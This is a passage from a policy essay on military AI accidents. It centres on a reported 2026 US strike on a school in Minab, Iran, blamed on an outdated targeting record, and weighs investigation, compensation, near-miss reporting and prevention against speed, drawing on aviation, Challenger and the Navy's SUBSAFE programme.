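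Confidentiality may prevent bereaved families from ever learning what witnesses told the safety board, so it should protect only those statements and leave logs, images and orders available to prosecutors. This arrangement would suit AI incidents well because a developer that fears a lawsuit is unlikely to volunteer its internal test results.

Investigators of an AI incident also have to find out whether the system's output changed the decision. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns against asking only whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target, because AI can also amplify existing failures. Investigators could give the original file to 20 new teams of analysts, include the AI output for only ten of them, and compare how many teams in each group approve the target. The teams should not know how the strike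 ended, and with so few of them, a small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

### The civilian-harm programme and its cuts

In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a bomber. A year later Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. To prevent harm, specialists would tell planners where civilians lived and worked, and would challenge the assumption that a target was military. After a strike, staff would assess reports of harm by a common procedure, record the results centrally and consider acknowledging the harm or offering payment. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would turn the findings into advice, so that one command could learn from another's mistakes.

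About 200 people once worked on this mission, including roughly 30 at the centre, according to Straight Arrow News, which cites ProPublica. Former personnel said the Trump administration cut around 90 per cent of the mission, leaving most commands with at most one adviser. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. The figures are approximate because nearly all of ProPublica's sources spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

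The New Indian Express, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. It is impossible to know whether a full team would have caught the mistake, but the cut left less time to check each target. Planners had to assess more than 1,000 targets within days. As a rough estimate, if the team had three 12-hour days for 1,000 targets, ten people could spend about 22 minutes on each, while one person would have about two. A specialist could find and inspect a recent satellite image in 22 minutes, but could do little more than read the database entry in two.

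In September 2026, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Pete Hegseth. One article of impeachment, quoted in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), accuses Hegseth of dismantling the programme, seeking to repeal the protections that Congress had required, and removing the most senior military lawyers. These are charges by a political opponent on this issue, not findings, but the staffing reports support the first. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has told Congress that his command is working to improve civilian-harm mitigation, and it held a symposium on the subject in October.

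### What the Pentagon did after Minab

US officials concluded within hours that their own forces were responsible, according to Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. On 7 March President Trump nevertheless said Iran was responsible. By then analysts had finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which also pointed to the United States.

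In a third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all relevant imagery and other intelligence. By early July, nobody had ordered this review, an omission that CNN's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that a full investigation had replaced it because an independent body had to do the work. One of the sources said both could have run at the same time. The agency's previous director had lost his job after its review of the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims, which probably discouraged officials from requesting another review.

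The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command but has not released the general's name. The general submitted a report to Central Command in April. Sources expected the inquiry to help determine fault. There is no public sign of a separate safety investigation with protected testimony.

On 19 May, Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Pentagon officials planned in October to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November, although officials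 said it had been all but complete for months. The Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was continuing. It had still not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war for Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

The defence bills in both chambers contain language meant to force disclosure. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could avoid this deadline by never declaring the report complete.

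The Army handled an inquiry into American deaths differently. On 1 March, a day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers in Kuwait. By mid-November the Army had produced a report of nearly 400 pages and briefed at least three of the families, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. It did not publish the report, and several relatives complained of a lack of accountability. But they at least received an explanation, and the families in Minab apparently have not received one.

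### More AI as the remedy

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for publication. Bloomberg reported the changes in September, and The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* summarises them. Staff now have stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike, and they use more open-source information about civilian activity nearby. The command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to the Maven software. Part of its purpose is to find evidence that would disqualify a target. It can re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian.

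There is a reasonable case for this. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Software that searches both systems could show a planner the note. *Humans — not AI — are to blame* reports that former officials and others who spoke to Semafor thought AI would have been unlikely to make the original mistake.

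But Maven cannot correct the authoritative database, so another program that draws on it will still receive the wrong entry. Planners may also read too much into a missing flag, as with Athena AI's unmarked hospitals. CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed existing warnings about outdated records for the sake of speed. If so, one more warning they can bypass may achieve little.

The Pentagon could test the new functions on 500 sites whose current use analysts have confirmed with recent evidence, including 50 that used to be military and are now civilian. Minab should not be among them, because the engineers presumably had it in mind when they wrote the software. One group of analysts would review the sites with the new functions and another without them, in the same amount of time. Because the department cut its civilian-harm specialists before it bought the software, a third group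 would work without the functions but with extra specialists. The testers would count how many civilian sites each group approved and how many military sites it wrongly rejected.

Combat results would take much longer to settle the question. Suppose that one strike in 1,000 hits a misidentified civilian site and the new functions halve this rate. A campaign of 13,000 strikes, roughly the number in the first month against Iran, might include seven such strikes instead of 13. But even if the functions did nothing, two such campaigns would differ by at least this much by chance about a quarter of the time. And if the functions did halve the rate but commanders used the time saved to strike twice as many targets, the expected number of mistakes would not fall.

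Such data can be hard to interpret, as in Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives figures from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, for the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths from 25 to 79, so deaths per strike rose by about a third. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that the system had reduced harm. The figures do not show that it increased harm either, because the United States relaxed its targeting rules in the same period and rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

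Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that without assessing the effects of operations that involve AI, "you can’t say whether your tools are making things better or worse". A simple first step would be to record which AI functions the planners used for each strike.

### Whom it is fair to blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it may be unfair to blame anyone for what a learning machine does, because people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so in some cases neither its maker nor its operator can predict and control it that well.

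Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the buyer that it could choose the wrong targets, and they didn't control what it learned later. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose those targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

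The main reply is that the people who fielded the weapon knew it was unpredictable. A man who lets a tiger loose in a street can't predict whom it will attack, but he is still to blame for releasing it. Similarly, an official who approves a weapon for use in towns before it has been realistically tested is to blame for taking that risk, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular deaths.

This reply is weaker when everyone was careful. Suppose the system was tested thoroughly and made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, but still killed a family. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as nobody may deserve it when a well-maintained missile veers off course. Sparrow's argument then depends on whether every wrongful death in war needs someone to blame, or whether it is enough that someone must explain the death and make amends. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior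 officer could accept responsibility in advance. This would give the officer a strong reason to read the test results, but an officer without the power to refuse the weapon would only be a scapegoat.

Minab is a poor example of a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because nothing published suggests that Maven learned behaviour that nobody could foresee. The faulty record was years old, and if commanders bypassed warnings about it, there are ordinary grounds for blame. The harder problem is that so many people contributed. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved multiple layers. Some military personnel expected Maven to catch outdated information, while Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according to Banner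 and Backbone's *Palantalk*. Each side may have thought that checking was the other's job. A contract can prevent this by naming who checks the age of each record.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the strike was a war crime, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether such a crime requires intent or only recklessness. The unpublished interviews would be important evidence of what commanders knew.

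### Compensation

Victims need help whether or not anyone was to blame. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that a government responsible for violating the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The United States can also make voluntary payments for lawful strikes without admitting liability. It had announced no compensation for the Minab families as of early October, according to journalist Jeremy Scahill in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

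The courts are unlikely to help victims' families. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives of some victims sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992 because US law does not allow such suits over combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, without admitting liability. The two countries had no diplomatic relations at the time, so a lack of diplomatic relations need not prevent payment now.

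If a strike involved AI, families would find it even harder to prove what went wrong, because the prompts and logs are classified. A payment scheme should therefore require proof that the strike caused the harm, but not proof that software malfunctioned.

### Reporting near misses

Armed forces can also learn from errors that injured nobody. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

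The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the scheme in 1976, and it became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, remove identifying details, and send out alerts about urgent hazards. The regulator cannot use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports, which are more useful for learning how errors happen than for measuring how often they happen.

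No military or public AI database appears to offer an equivalent. The US Air Force has a protected reporting programme, the Airman Safety Action Program, but it was not designed for an intelligence analyst who receives a wrong summary from a chatbot. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, relies largely on press reports, as does the OECD's monitor. They could record the near-boarding of the Chinese cargo ship only after someone told CNN about it. In 2024 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, started a scheme that shares anonymised AI incident reports among its members. This is closer to the aviation model, but a public scheme is unsuitable for reports on classified operations.

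The reporting programme in the House defence bill would cover near misses, but it is not yet law. The department is also weak at learning from experience. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the department did not systematically collect lessons even from its purchases of AI, because its policies did not require this. The department agreed to change those policies.

A military version of the aviation reporting system would need a host that has security clearances and is outside the reporters' chain of command. Removing names would often not be enough to protect reporters, because everyone on a ship may know which of its three analysts was on duty. The host could combine similar reports before sharing them. The aviation rule that denies waivers for deliberate violations also needs changing, because it would exclude analysts who chose to use an unapproved chatbot.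 That would discourage some of the reports that armed forces most need. They could waive the penalty for analysts who promptly report such a violation and keep it for those who hide one.

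## Prevention and response compared

Reporting near misses lets an armed force correct a fault before anyone dies from it, but only once the fault has appeared in use. Proactive ethics aims to find the fault earlier. The argument for investing in prevention, instead of relying on response, has four premises:

1. Some harms are irreversible.
2. An error can recur in many operations before anyone corrects it.
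3. Many causes of incidents are foreseeable.
4. Prevention costs less than it saves.

### How well the premises hold up

Investigations cannot reverse some harms, such as the deaths of the children in Minab. But acting too late can also cause irreversible harm, because a crew that holds fire on a real missile may die. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to favour prevention only where caution doesn't itself kill people. Some errors can also be reversed for a while, as when US forces could still call off the boarding of the Chinese cargo ship.

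The Boeing 737 MAX shows that an error can recur even in an industry that investigates every crash. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to the crash of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way less than five months later. Because every copy of a program has the same flaw, an error can easily recur wherever the program is used. But engineers only have to fix the flaw once and can distribute the correction quickly, so the risk of recurrence depends on how long the fix takes.

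In Minab the cause was easy to foresee. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that the school had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but that satellite images show a wall between them by 2016. Similarly, on the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that cold could make the rubber seals fail. NASA launched anyway, and seven astronauts died.

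However, people may remember only the warnings that came true. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, report that the shuttle had over 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing it to fly with a potential problem unresolved. A manager who read them all in 1985 could not have known which one would kill the crew. The claim that causes are foreseeable is most useful where one easy check covers a whole class of causes. Comparing every old site record with a recent image is such a check, because nobody has to guess which record is wrong.

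The hardest premise to test is that prevention avoids more harm than it causes, because no published study seems to have measured this for military AI. The GAO's survey of ten projects recorded which steps teams had taken, but not how much harm those steps avoided. The answer probably varies by use. Suppose a grave error kills 20 civilians and a set of checks prevents one such error in every 1,000 operations. The checks then save one life per 50 operations. If the delay they cause leads to more than one death per 50 operations, they do more harm than good. This is unlikely for a planned strike on a building, but quite possible when a platoon is under fire.

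### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that each strike or other operation has a 0.2 per cent chance of a grave error, such as hitting a misidentified civilian building. Prevention halves this chance from the start. Response cuts it by 80 per cent, but only after an error has occurred and investigators have corrected its cause. On average, the first error comes at operation 500 and the correction takes another 1,000 operations, so response takes effect at operation 1,500.

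| Expected grave errors | 1,000 operations | 4,000 operations | 10,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Prevention only | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Response only | 2 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Both | 1 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

In a short campaign, response prevents no errors because the campaign ends before the correction arrives. Over 10,000 operations, it does better than prevention. With response alone, the force makes three errors in the first 1,500 operations (1,500 × 0.002) and 3.4 in the other 8,500 (8,500 × 0.0004), for a total of 6.4. With both measures, the first error comes later, at about operation 1,000, which also delays the correction, so 3.6 errors remain rather than 3.2, half the total with response alone. These figures assume that the first error occurs at its expected time, but averaging over all possible times gives almost the same totals.

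The reversal happens because response removes a larger share of errors than prevention does, but only in later operations. If prevention removes a share *a* of errors throughout the campaign, and response removes a share *r* from operation *T* onwards, then response removes more errors in total once the number of operations exceeds *rT* / (*r* − *a*). With the numbers above, this is 0.8 × 1,500 / 0.3, or 4,000 operations. If *r* is no larger than *a*, response never removes more errors than prevention.

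The assumption that response removes 80 per cent of errors is generous, because correcting one fault removes only the errors it causes. If an outdated database accounts for 30 per cent of grave errors, even a perfect correction leaves about 15 errors in 10,000 operations, compared with ten under prevention. Investigators do, however, know which fault caused the harm, whereas design reviewers have to spread their effort over many possible faults.

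The delay before a correction also matters a lot, especially in a fast campaign, where more operations take place during it. US forces carried out about 13,000 strikes in the first month against Iran, or more than 400 a day. At that pace, 1,000 operations take less than three days. The general who investigated the Minab strike submitted a report in April, after that first month had ended. If the correction takes 13,000 operations instead of 1,000, response does not overtake prevention until operation 36,000.

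The model assumes that somebody notices the first error, but a strike on a farmer whom analysts recorded as a fighter may go unnoticed, unlike a strike on a school. If the force discovers only half of its grave errors, the correction comes at operation 2,000 on average and response leaves 7.2 errors in 10,000 operations. The model also assumes that the system and the enemy stay the same, and it leaves out the money and time that both measures require and the targets missed because of them.

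The model's most serious omission is severity, because it counts every error equally. If an error starts a war between nuclear powers, there may be no later operations to apply the lesson to. The measure that matters is then the number of operations before the first error, which prevention doubles from 500 to 1,000 and response does not change.

### Accidents that nobody foresees

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that prevention could work in some systems, however careful people are. He developed this view after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, and the operators saw contradictory instrument readings. They had been trained for the faults they expected, but not for this combination.

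Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable, or "normal". One is interactive complexity, where parts of the system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. The other is tight coupling, where there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one quickly spreads to the others. Safety devices may make things worse by adding complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

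The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear weapons in a 1993 book. A summary of his research, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why even these weapons are not fully safe: extra safety devices often share a hidden weakness, failures spread quickly, and people with interests of their own do not learn properly from accidents. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) describes how a faulty computer chip caused a false warning of a massive Soviet missile attack in June 1980. It also describes how the US Air Force resisted new safety features for its warheads in the 1970s because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

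Military AI seems to fit normal accident theory well. A targeting platform may link sensors, old databases, language models and tired people so closely that one wrong entry reaches a weapon within hours. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI a broader role in a system makes the system harder to understand and normal accidents more frequent. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 looks like a normal accident because it resulted from a precaution, radar interference and an automatic firing mode, none of which would have destroyed the aircraft alone.

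Other researchers replied to Perrow by studying "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that people and AI systems in high-risk uses, including weapons, need to work together as high-reliability organisations. But carriers and air traffic control are weak evidence against Perrow. Dulac and colleagues point out that air traffic control is loosely coupled because controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors. Researchers also observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather.

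Dulac and colleagues' own reply is better. They argue that engineers can remove a hazard without predicting everything that might trigger it. A ship, for example, needs lifeboats whatever makes it sink. Perrow mostly considered adding backup devices, but engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. An army could require a separate human order before any launcher leaves standby and fires. Then a false track could not cause a launch on its own, whether it came from radar interference, a software fault or an enemy trick.

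Perrow also didn't think every disaster was a normal accident. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he blamed the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger explosion and the Chernobyl meltdown on serious managerial failures. By that standard, the leaked findings on Minab describe a managerial failure rather than a normal accident, because someone had left an old record uncorrected.

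The number of accidents matters even when some are inevitable. In the model, the chance of at least one grave error in 10,000 operations is more than 99.99 per cent with or without prevention, but prevention reduces the expected number from 20 to 10. Perrow's pessimism is more convincing for systems in which a single accident would be intolerable, and he concluded that people should not build them.

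### The case for speed

Pete Hegseth objects to prevention because it takes time. His AI strategy of January 2026 says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that models don't quite do what their users want. The Department of War is to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One project is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

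There is a serious argument for fielding military AI before it is fully reliable. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. An army that waits a year for a reliable defence against drones may lose many soldiers. Peacetime tests also can't reproduce a clever enemy, so engineers learn some things only after units start using a system. And if the more careful side loses the war, its standards may not protect anyone.

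Fast updates can also make operations safer by correcting faults sooner. If the force in the model corrects the fault within 100 operations instead of 1,000, response alone leaves 5 errors in 10,000 operations instead of 6.4.

But replacing the whole model quickly can have the opposite effect. Suppose the force installs a new model every 1,000 operations, and each has new faults that are as frequent as the old ones. No correction then lasts long enough to help, and the force makes 20 errors in 10,000 operations. Testing each model before use would still halve that number. In practice, some faults, such as outdated records, would survive a change of model, so response would still be of some use. But a force that changes models often has more reason to test each one beforehand, because it has less time to learn from experience.

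The strategy's wording on testing is ambiguous. It orders officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation". This could mean removing whatever slows tests down, or that tests are among the obstacles. In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the department now treated barriers to testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. That fits the first reading slightly better. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for measuring success by speed of adoption rather than performance. This is somewhat overstated, since the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact". But it doesn't call for a count of errors, and the department can't tell without one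 whether speed is making its operations safer or more dangerous.

Much of the existing delay has little to do with ethics. Courtney, a Navy officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. Each service sets its own standard of evidence, so if the Air Force has certified an engine-monitoring program, the Navy may have to retest it from the beginning. Courtney proposes common standards and a tiered certification process, which could save months without removing any test that protects people. The Navy would still need to check the differences between an aircraft engine and a ship's turbine.

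Congress has also limited how far the military can rush AI. Courtney notes that the defence act for 2026 requires a team to assess AI models against standards for performance, testing and ethical use. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive this requirement because it is statutory.

Neither of the two risks Hegseth compares is always greater, because both vary from one system to another. Every week without a working drone defence may lead to deaths, while a week without a new chatbot for intelligence reports probably does very little harm. Moving too fast can also endanger national security. A chatbot's mistake almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship, which risked a confrontation with the main rival in the race that Hegseth wants to win.

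### If AI makes strikes more accurate

A related argument is that AI protects civilians, so delaying it exposes them to worse methods. The revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed, says that AI will improve targeting and can compare data from several sources to verify it. Some targeting experts also hope that software will compare planned targets with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might have identified the school in Minab.

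Suppose the existing method makes a grave error in 0.3 per cent of operations. A new AI system would make one in 0.2 per cent if the force fielded it immediately, or in 0.1 per cent if the force first tested and changed it while using the existing method for another 1,000 operations. Over those 1,000 operations, fielding the system immediately leads to two errors and testing it first leads to three, so the delay causes more deaths. Over 10,000 operations, fielding it immediately leads to 20 errors and testing it first leads to 12. Testing first is better if the force expects to carry out more than 2,000 operations.

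This calculation assumes the force knows the error rate before it has run the tests. As with the vehicle detector, the rate may rise in new terrain, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that such failures can be hard to detect. If the true rate there is 0.5 per cent, fielding the system immediately makes things worse, and it may be some time before anyone notices. A force can avoid much of this dilemma by running the new system alongside the old method for a while and comparing their answers before acting on the new ones.

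"Accurate" can mean hitting the chosen building or choosing the right one. If the leaked findings are right, a better guidance system would not have saved the children in Minab, but a better check of the record might have. The two kinds of accuracy need separate tests, because hitting the chosen building is not evidence that it was the right choice.

The doctrine also expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations", and the extra strikes could cancel out the benefit of a lower error rate unless the faster campaign also ends the war sooner. The doctrine does warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". But it also says that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", and at that speed people would have little time to think.

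### Reviews that reassure too much

Barkett and colleagues argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. They draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from a safety rule as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. Shuttle engineers, for example, documented damage to the booster seals, but each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

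NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one before the Challenger disaster, but this record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. With so few flights, the true risk could still have been as high as about 12 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. The record of nuclear weapons also looks more reassuring than it should. In 1961, a B-52 bomber dropped two nuclear bombs over North Carolina. Borrie writes that one of them began to detonate and that a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Sagan therefore wanted those who say the weapons are safe to prove it, instead of pointing to "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

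A review can lose nearly all its benefit if it makes analysts less careful. Suppose that a targeting system makes a wrong proposal in 0.4 per cent of operations and analysts catch half of these, so errors get through in 0.2 per cent of operations. Reviewers then improve the system until it makes a wrong proposal in only 0.2 per cent of operations, and a senior official certifies it. If analysts trust the certificate and now catch only one error in ten, errors get through in 0.18 per cent of operations, almost as many as before. There is some evidence that people react this way. The West Point cadets switched to an adviser's answer almost twice as often when the instructions described it as extensively tested, although its answers were no better.

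These are good reasons to distrust weak reviews, but they don't show that reviews in general fail. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters because they were well documented, and they acknowledge that the cases cannot show how often such drift ends in failure. Many organisations with similar pressures and reviews may never have had a disaster. In the 737 MAX case, Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled engineers who raised concerns. This suggests that the problem was more the reviewers' lack of independence than review itself.

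Barkett and colleagues also recommend more prevention. They want safety staff who can stop a release without permission from the managers who want to ship it, written answers to objections, and new safety evidence for each new generation of a system. They also recommend that teams imagine, before a launch, that it has failed and work out which decisions could have led to the failure. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy on responsible AI made a similar point, according to Courtney, when it rejected a "simple 'ethical review'" before purchase.

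Kamminga (2022), in *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile*, takes a more moderate view of unenforced ethical promises. He accepts that critics may call the Pentagon's principles "ethics-washing", but argues that announcing them publicly forced the department to answer for any gap between principle and practice. The GAO survey partly supports him, because auditors could compare projects with the department's own guidelines, though it is less clear that the comparison has changed any project.

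### The submarines after Thresher

The US Navy has run a preventive programme long enough to give some idea whether it works. On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test, and all 129 people aboard died. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) describes the probable sequence. A pipe joint failed and the engine room flooded. Salt water caused short circuits, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

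The Navy had a warning before it lost Thresher. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, as many as they could check without delaying the vessel. They found that 14 per cent of these were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints in the whole submarine would have been bad.

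Within two months the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). Its only aims are to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure that it can surface if water gets in. For every relevant part, workers must produce records of the design, material, fabrication and tests, and sign for their work. The Navy does not certify a part without this evidence, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Opening a certified system for repair restarts the process for that system.

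Three separate offices share control. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, technical authorities set requirements and decide on exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. A manager who is behind schedule therefore can't waive a requirement. Each year, staff also listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), an account by the command that runs SUBSAFE, confirms these figures. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines in the 60 years after 1963.

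This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect. Submarines of the 1920s were primitive, and losses had already become rarer after the Second World War, when the Navy lost Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958 and then Thresher. Cochino sank after battery explosions and Stickleback after a collision, neither of which SUBSAFE is mainly designed to prevent. Thresher is therefore the only clearly comparable loss in the 18 years before the programme. At that rate, the Navy would have expected about three such losses in the next 60 years, with about a 4 per cent chance of none. Luck is an unlikely but possible explanation, and designs and training also improved over the same decades.

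A volunteer team that studied thousands of pages of declassified records argues in a U.S. Naval Institute article that SUBSAFE could have prevented the loss of Thresher. This is plausible, since the programme would not have accepted a sample of 145 joints with so many failures.

In the mid-1980s, after several incidents involving certified parts, reviewers of SUBSAFE found "complacency fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals. Barkett and colleagues describe the same drift. The Navy had strengthened its independent audits in 1985, and the reviewers found the problem before any certified submarine sank. Prevention also needs people who look for its failures and correct them.

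Armed forces could copy parts of this for AI. A narrow programme might check only whether a target matches its record. It could require a dated image and the signature of a person who compared the image with the record, and give the power to grant exceptions to someone who is not responsible for the number of strikes.

Other parts of SUBSAFE would not transfer to military AI. The program guards against water pressure, which engineers understand and which, unlike an enemy, doesn't adapt. An AI system may get a new model every few months, while a pipe joint stays the same until someone repairs it. The Navy knows when a submarine sinks, but a force may never learn that it struck the wrong house. SUBSAFE also covers only a few dozen vessels, so the Navy can keep a record of each part for decades. The Navy created the program only after 129 people had died, so it is an example of successful response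 as well as prevention.

### Weapons that no review could justify

Some people think better reviews are the wrong goal because certain weapons should not exist. Antonio Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" and wants a ban. On this view, a machine that selects and kills a person wrongs that person even if it makes no mistake, because nobody has decided that this particular person should die. A low error rate in testing doesn't address this objection.

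A second argument for prohibition is that some systems cannot be tested enough. Borrie notes that most people would refuse to board an airliner with a one in 10,000 chance of crashing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less often than that, testers need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. For one in a million, they need about three million. No one can run that many realistic trials of a nuclear crisis. If a single error could destroy a country, reviewers can never have enough evidence to approve the system, so Perrow's advice not to build it is sound.

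The argument from evidence is weaker for weapons that do limited damage. A gun that defends a ship against missiles can fail without causing a catastrophe, and testers can fire it thousands of times. The moral argument also applies less clearly to such a gun, since it shoots at objects. The moral argument is strongest against weapons that target people, where the dispute is mainly about values. Someone may reasonably ask whether it is worse for a machine to choose a victim than for an exhausted officer to approve 200 names in an hour, although the officer can at least refuse, and can answer for the decision later.

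It can be hard to say what a ban on autonomous weapons would have prevented. On 6 July 2026, for example, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that human operators directed the drone towards the station and that its software then picked a specific target, probably propane tanks. Such a ban would probably have covered this drone, but people had already decided to attack a petrol station and could have done so with an ordinary drone.

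A ban would also not cover most of the AI that armed forces use before anyone fires. Neither the Minab strike nor the false report about the Chinese ship appears to have involved an autonomous weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise proposed definitions that cover only "full autonomy" or machines with superhuman learning, because these exclude most systems already in use. They would base oversight on how a system behaves and extend it to software that only advises on the use of force.

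States agreed in September 2026 on the basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and scheduled a UN review conference for 16 to 20 November to consider the next steps. Even if they agree on a ban, someone will have to decide whether it covers a particular weapon, and whether a software update changes the answer. Those decisions require tests, records and reviewers with the power to refuse approval, so a ban would still depend on design review.
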